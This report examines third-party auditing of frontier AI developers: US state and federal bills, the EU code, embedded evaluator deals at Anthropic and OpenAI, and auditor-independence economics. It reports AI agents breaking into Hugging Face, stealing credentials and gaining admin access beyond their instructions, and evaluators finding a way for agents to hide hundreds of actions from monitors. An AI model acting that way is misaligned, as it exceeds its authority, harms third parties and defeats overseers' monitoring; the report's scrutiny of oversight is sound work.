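Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that the other two states had left out. Under SB 315, a developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers amended the bill to answer concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. The amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what audits should include and how developers can protect proprietary information. They also moved the start of the audits from 2027 to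 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

California legislators have also tried to organise the supply of auditors through two bills introduced in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Such a register doesn't make anyone buy an audit, but it could later help a legislature that wants to require one.

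### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies to obtain independent external evaluations only if they sign its safety and security chapter, and only for models that pose systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that has already met the code's requirements. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

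The second exemption accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to help end it. If the developer offers poor terms or short deadlines, qualified evaluators may decline, and the developer can then report that it found none. The exemption's effect therefore depends largely on whether the EU's AI Office, which reads the developers' reports, questions how they searched.

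### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

The first check is an annual compliance audit of "large" developers, meaning those that over the past three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework and examines its internal controls. The developer may pay the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking.

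An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find only violations of that framework, so a company with a vague framework can pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. The bill partly corrects this by having a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The second check assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. It applies to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, puts their number at roughly five. Each must retain an "independent verification organization" that the under secretary has licensed. The verifier also covers models the developer uses only internally, and must report at least every six months. Each report goes to the government and the developer at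 the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a first order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and disobeying an order can bring fines of up to $10 million a day. The verifier could therefore affect a release, which ARC, the team that tested GPT-4, had no way to do in 2023.

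The standard is harder to apply than it looks from the procedure. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $50 billion. It passes if its anticipated benefits are worth $100 billion and fails if they are worth $40 billion. The verifier would have to judge a business forecast as well as a safety system, and a developer could pass by forecasting larger benefits.

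The bill's audit requirement also has gaps. It applies only above $50 million in revenue, so a company that spent $10 billion on training and sold nothing would escape it. Such a company would still have to publish a report on each model it deploys and report serious incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the bill for adding these duties, since the June draft placed no obligations on a well-funded developer with no revenue. The under secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if dangerous models get cheaper to train.

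Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. This comes close to the blanket protection that Brundage and colleagues warn against. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

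The following table compares the rules. Unless a row says otherwise, it describes duties in force or already enacted.

| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders check, and against which standard | Who chooses them | What is published | Main penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, yearly | Developer | Redacted audit report | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Audits would have begun in January 2026 |
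| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No compulsory check | Not applicable | Safety framework and model reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No compulsory check | Not applicable | Safety framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer's compliance, yearly | Developer | Safety framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
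| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Systemic risks of the model, with the two exemptions | Developer | Summaries where needed; full report goes to the AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
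| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification (proposed) | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion over three years | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Developer, among licensed bodies | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day | One year after the first suitable licence |

Where an audit is compulsory, the developer still chooses the auditor. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have both taken this approach.

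### Why several laws stopped at disclosure

A legislature can require developers to publish information they already have without building anything new, but an audit requirement depends on having enough auditors. Only a few hundred people work in the field worldwide, so a law covering every model above the American threshold could create more demand than they could meet.

A narrow law may not need many auditors. If five companies each needed two reports a year, and each report took a team of 20 about five weeks, as an INPO inspection of a nuclear plant did, the work would take 1,000 person-weeks a year, or about 22 full-time staff. The harder problem is finding people who are qualified, independent of the developers and acceptable to both sides on security. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by delaying its second check until a year after the under secretary licenses a verifier with room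 for a client. An administration that disliked the law could delay that check indefinitely by not licensing any verifiers.

The lack of a standard may be a greater obstacle than the lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposed federal framework and found that its audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist, such as an accepted measure of loss of control. It objected that the plan "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences". The steamboat act of 1838 had the same fault. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar view from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, who said in December 2026 that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He suggested using the work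 of established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

This is a reasonable objection to requiring a detailed pass mark, but a weaker objection to requiring any audit. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described or followed its own release procedure. An early mandate may also help create the missing standard, because auditors learn from doing audits. The risk is that auditors get used to weak methods before better ones are developed, and that the public trusts their certificates in the meantime.

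Industry opposition made publication, the less demanding requirement, attractive. Audits expose secrets and can delay releases, while publication lets developers choose most of their own words. But opposition alone cannot explain the outcome, because Illinois passed an audit clause that New York and California had dropped. Illinois lawmakers gave developers more time and clearer protection for secrets, and they could build on laws already enacted in California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical, so the audit was the main new burden.

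### The threat of federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. State legislators who considered requiring audits in 2025 and 2026 had to ask whether Congress or the White House would override their laws.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a ban to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information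 Center, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to override state law.

White House pressure can work even without that power. A Utah bill, HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Legislators elsewhere had reason to doubt that an audit clause would survive, since the White House had fought a disclosure bill in a state its own party controls.

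According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's law directs officials to list any federal audit rules that are equivalent to or stricter than its own. It also gives developers a way to meet the state's requirements by following those federal rules.

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have required audits every six months and, in exchange, barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Labor unions and consumer groups rejected it within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the bar on state regulation. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft, as written, would do more harm than good.

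The FRONTIER Act proposes a narrower preemption of state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed that version, the only audit mandate already enacted might lose force before the Act's own mandate began.

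Trahan revised her proposal after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that her November 19 outline would set a federal floor, preserving state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

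The bill had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two House committees with jurisdiction over the bill. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Obernolte hopes to pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3. The article appears to describe the broader June draft. Lieu is writing a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. At the panel Keith covered, Butler did not expect a president to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

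### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support some mandates

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and said that Congress should set the rules. Two years later it backed the federal audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, and notes that OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill. Anthropic's position changed less, since it had cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047. It later endorsed SB 53 and negotiated over the terms of the Illinois audit.

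One explanation is that both companies already pay for more outside testing than most rivals and want a mandate to make the others pay too. In the example with five developers, a company that audits alone ends up with −1, and one that audits along with everybody else ends up with 7. A developer that intends to buy audits anyway therefore gains 8 from a law that makes its rivals buy them too. If this explanation is right, the companies support mandates out of self-interest, which happens to coincide with the public interest.

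The other explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A leading developer can afford an audit more easily than a newcomer. It can help decide what auditors look for, and it may accept a modest federal audit in exchange for an end to stricter state laws. OpenAI has endorsed the matching state laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Its support came after the Hugging Face break-in had damaged its reputation and made some regulation more likely.

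The texts give limited support to the idea that audits are meant to keep newcomers out. The FRONTIER Act requires annual audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, three audits at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, or less than 0.2% of that spending. Even audits several times deeper would have little effect on whether such a company survived.

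A more serious possibility is that developers capture regulation through the standard and through preemption. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write the tests through their planned standards authority, a law that requires an audit without defining it might make those tests compulsory for everybody. Lawmakers can't just exclude the companies, because they know the technology best. The FRONTIER Act leaves the minimum requirements to the under secretary and lets verifiers propose their own methods. This reduces the developers' influence if the under secretary has enough expert staff to question them.

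Trahan's revision could help distinguish between the two explanations. A company that wants its rivals to face the same audit loses little if a state may demand more, but a company that wants relief from state rules loses the main benefit it sought. The evidence would still be imperfect, because fifty different audit rules would also burden a developer that took safety seriously.

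## What did developers concede to outside evaluators in 2026?

No American law in force in 2026 required developers to give outside evaluators access, but Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that autumn to accept embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff and internal systems. The two companies made similar promises in September, but by late November they had granted very different terms.

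### Terms before the summer

For METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. But METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the test (METR, 2026). OpenAI also saw outside assessment mainly as a check on models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them.

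Anthropic already tolerated harsh reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR considered the results weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

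Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun to let outsiders attack the systems that monitor their AI agents. METR published its results from Anthropic in March. OpenAI's exercise ran from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two testers, from METR and Redwood Research, could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. Among other faults, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the faults that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

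OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

### From the break-in to the White House Accord

On the day that exercise began, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 700 agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

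METR and Redwood published their investigation on August 26. They stood by the findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but Reuters reports that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry that developers would be deterred from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry gives developers some influence even over reports they have no right to approve.

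More incidents became public from late August. The news site TechCrunch counted roughly one incident every two weeks of agents acting outside their instructions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). CNBC (2026) reports that several researchers also left Anthropic and warned that the technology threatened human existence.

After these departures, Amodei published an essay on September 12 that called for slower development and promised to embed evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out the evaluators' own minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

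On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not specify how the evaluator should work. Trump called it "morally binding", though signing was voluntary. The Accord asks for much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A developer could arguably satisfy it with one narrow test by one outside firm.

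### The bargaining over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

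Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, who were still learning how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer's monitoring exercise was evidently an exception to that practice.

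Information that a company regards as a trade secret may also be evidence of risk. For example, a model's architecture can affect whether the model reasons in readable text, which a monitor can follow much more easily than reasoning done only in internal numbers. Redacting the architectural details would protect them from competitors, but it would also keep the public from learning why the monitor might fail.

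Anthropic changed its position first. One of Reuters' sources said its talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8. Reuters published its article the following week, so publication could not have prompted the change, though its reporters may already have been asking questions. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

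### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. Within days of the Accord's signing, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According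 to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter of October 8 adds that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also cited a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

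Outsiders cannot check either account. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff did not comment. This is weak evidence, because outsiders did not know what the investigation had found and employees had reasons to keep quiet whichever side they believed.

The dismissals can deter other employees from talking to outside evaluators, even if OpenAI was right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid evaluators altogether. OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining what kinds of sharing it forbids, without discussing the three cases.

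### Anthropic's three tiers

Under the October agreement, six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. To prevent leaks, the agreement separates the six from METR's other staff.

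Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public.
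- In the third tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

Anthropic has said that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator in the first tier lacks that freedom. Anthropic treats the tier as a trial period and will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. But Anthropic alone decides when to promote an evaluator, so a new one has a reason to soften its criticism in its first report.

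METR had already published an unfavourable review of an Anthropic report in May, so its main gain was probably access to much of the internal evidence behind such reports. The arrangement probably reaches no higher than AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, because METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that the six would face the same overwhelming volume of documents as employees and would spend most of their time keeping up with it. Banks get larger teams and have decades of experience with examinations.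 They also cannot remove their examiners, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. OpenAI gave each a separate task, and thezvi quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

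- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough that an evaluator could disprove them if they were false. Brundage and colleagues had complained that developers seldom made such claims, so in this respect the programme improves on most earlier testing.

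METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and the two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

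The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's four agreements.

| Term | Anthropic, October 15 | OpenAI, November 16 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six from METR | Six from Apollo; no figures reported for the others |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce; none reported for METR or Goodfire |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems, depending on the task; no access to internal Slack messages |
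| Staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Who sets the scope | METR controls its methods and criteria, and may report on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each evaluator agree on it beforehand |
| Who may redact, and on what grounds | Anthropic, in narrow categories defined in advance; METR may dispute a redaction publicly | OpenAI, to protect confidential information; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
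| Does anyone check compliance with the developer's own commitments? | METR may assess the company's practices, but no compulsory check is reported | None of the four assessments covers this, according to thezvi |

The rules on what employees say could matter as much as those on documents. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the test records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers will not learn about the cancelled test. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block publication of any fact for which an employee is the only source.

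OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This concedes more than OpenAI did in June, when its communications team could review METR's whole post. Transluce has less freedom because it cannot tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

Several researchers thought the November terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. She said these interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list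 contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Korbak called the pledge of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing fails if the company hires auditors for a specific job. Balesni recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he had asked colleagues why evaluators had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Both men had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, so they were not neutral, but the published terms support their main point.

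METR also got narrower terms than it had wanted. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an evaluator's team.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that its procedures balanced deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that evaluators would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Limits on a first trial are reasonable when a leak could help a rival or a criminal. But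 Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, which weakens the argument that a lack of standards required narrow terms.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Thezvi points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12. He still welcomed the agreements as a first step, because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. The pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI may still fulfil it, but it had not done so by late November.

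### Google, Meta and xAI after the Accord

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the Accord, but there is much less public evidence of what they have done since. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes no project with any of the three between the signing and November 5. For the same period, it includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the results of OpenAI's monitoring exercise. Google, Meta and xAI may have used other evaluators or kept the work confidential.

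Google and Meta took part in METR's risk assessment in early 2026. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access for evaluations.

METR may also lack the staff to repeat the Anthropic arrangement elsewhere. CNBC reports that it employs fewer than 50 people full time. If OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each wanted six people as well, METR would need 30 for the five companies, more than 60% of its full-time staff.

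### What the timing can show

Embedded evaluation was already growing before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic says it has been building its system of tiers since 2025, and METR had completed its monitoring exercise there by March 2026. OpenAI's exercise began the day it disclosed the incident, so the two sides had probably agreed on it beforehand. The incident may have led OpenAI to allow a public investigation and made it harder for both companies to back out of embedded evaluation.

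OpenAI had a more severe accident than Anthropic but did not grant better terms, so the severity of a developer's own accident did not decide how much it conceded. An accident can also make a company more cautious with evaluators, because their findings may later help people who sue it. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its agreements, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit cannot have started the programme, because OpenAI had been finalising the contracts since at least October 9.

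Employees were pressing both companies. Before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. The departures from Anthropic came shortly before Amodei's pledge, which suggests that they influenced him. OpenAI dismissed three of the people who had argued most openly for working with outsiders, but it still signed agreements six weeks later, on narrower terms than those three had wanted.

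Reuters also notes that both companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings. Reassuring investors is a reason to accept an audit, but a report that exposed a trade secret or a serious fault could lower the share price.

The threat of legislation grew over the same months. Illinois had adopted its audit requirement in July, and the FRONTIER Act was before Congress. In September, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the California bills on private certifiers and AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day he signed. OpenAI also promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". But Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and signalled that he would leave them alone, so in the autumn the threat came more from the states and a future Congress than from the White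 House.

Altman made his pledge within hours of Amodei's, so the two decisions were not independent. OpenAI may have feared that silence would look bad once its closest rival had promised openness, much as the theory of unraveling predicts. Rivalry is therefore another possible cause, and because the two pledges count as little more than one case, it is hard to tell the possible causes apart.

Google and Meta offer a limited comparison. They signed the same Accord and faced the same state and federal proposals, but both have been listed companies for years, and neither had an incident as prominent as OpenAI's. If they have made no similar agreements, the threat of law was not enough on its own to produce them in 2026. Neither company is on METR's list, which is consistent with this explanation, but they may have hired another evaluator.

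## Who pays the auditor, and can the auditor stay independent?

Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, but another, METR, takes no payment from the companies it assesses. In finance and many other industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Developers may accept such audits more readily because they can pick the auditor and negotiate the terms. But an auditor that depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to overlook the client's faults.

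### How repeat business rewards leniency

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and can either report it or play it down. If the auditor reports it, the client becomes more likely to hire someone else next year. Let d be the increase in that likelihood, and V the profit the auditor expects from the client in later years. If the auditor plays the fault down, there is a chance, p, that someone will expose the omission, which would cost the auditor L in fines, damages and lost clients. An auditor that cared only about money would report the fault if

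p × L > d × V

In a hypothetical case, an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from a client, and an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor an expected $500,000. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $4 million, the expected cost of leniency is only $200,000.

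The auditor would report the fault if someone else assigned its clients, because d would be zero. It would also report it if inspectors re-examined enough of its work to raise p to 20%, since leniency would then cost it $800,000. But if the client also bought consulting worth another $3 million in profit to the auditor, reporting the fault would cost the auditor $2 million, and the inspections would no longer be enough to make it report.

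Having developers pay their own auditors also affects which developers want an audit. A lenient auditor is of little use to a developer with few faults, which would pass an honest audit anyway, but it lets a developer with serious faults get a certificate without paying to fix them. If customers, insurers and courts treat all certificates alike, the developers most eager for a lenient audit may be those whose audits do least for public safety. TRUSTe's website seals fit this pattern. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate will end up approving those companies without proper scrutiny.

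### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the state regulator on 473 of these plants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

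The economists randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
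- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were falsified. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people.

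The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest change relative to the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts because an accurate report would expose them to the regulator's harshest penalties, which it reserved for extreme violations.

The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or the fixed fee. Conditions were also favourable, because the audits were compulsory, the regulator could close a plant, and a second team could measure the same chimney soon after the first. Nobody has a comparable instrument for checking an auditor's report that an AI model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

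### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in 1974. The accounting scholars John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

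The system failed much more seriously with mortgage securities. As Scholl describes it, banks packaged loans and paid agencies to certify the packages as AAA, the safest grade. If an agency employee doubted that a package deserved the grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. A few large banks arranged most of these deals, so an agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of work. Agencies also usually earned their full fee only if the bank used the rating. In the formula, both d and V were high.

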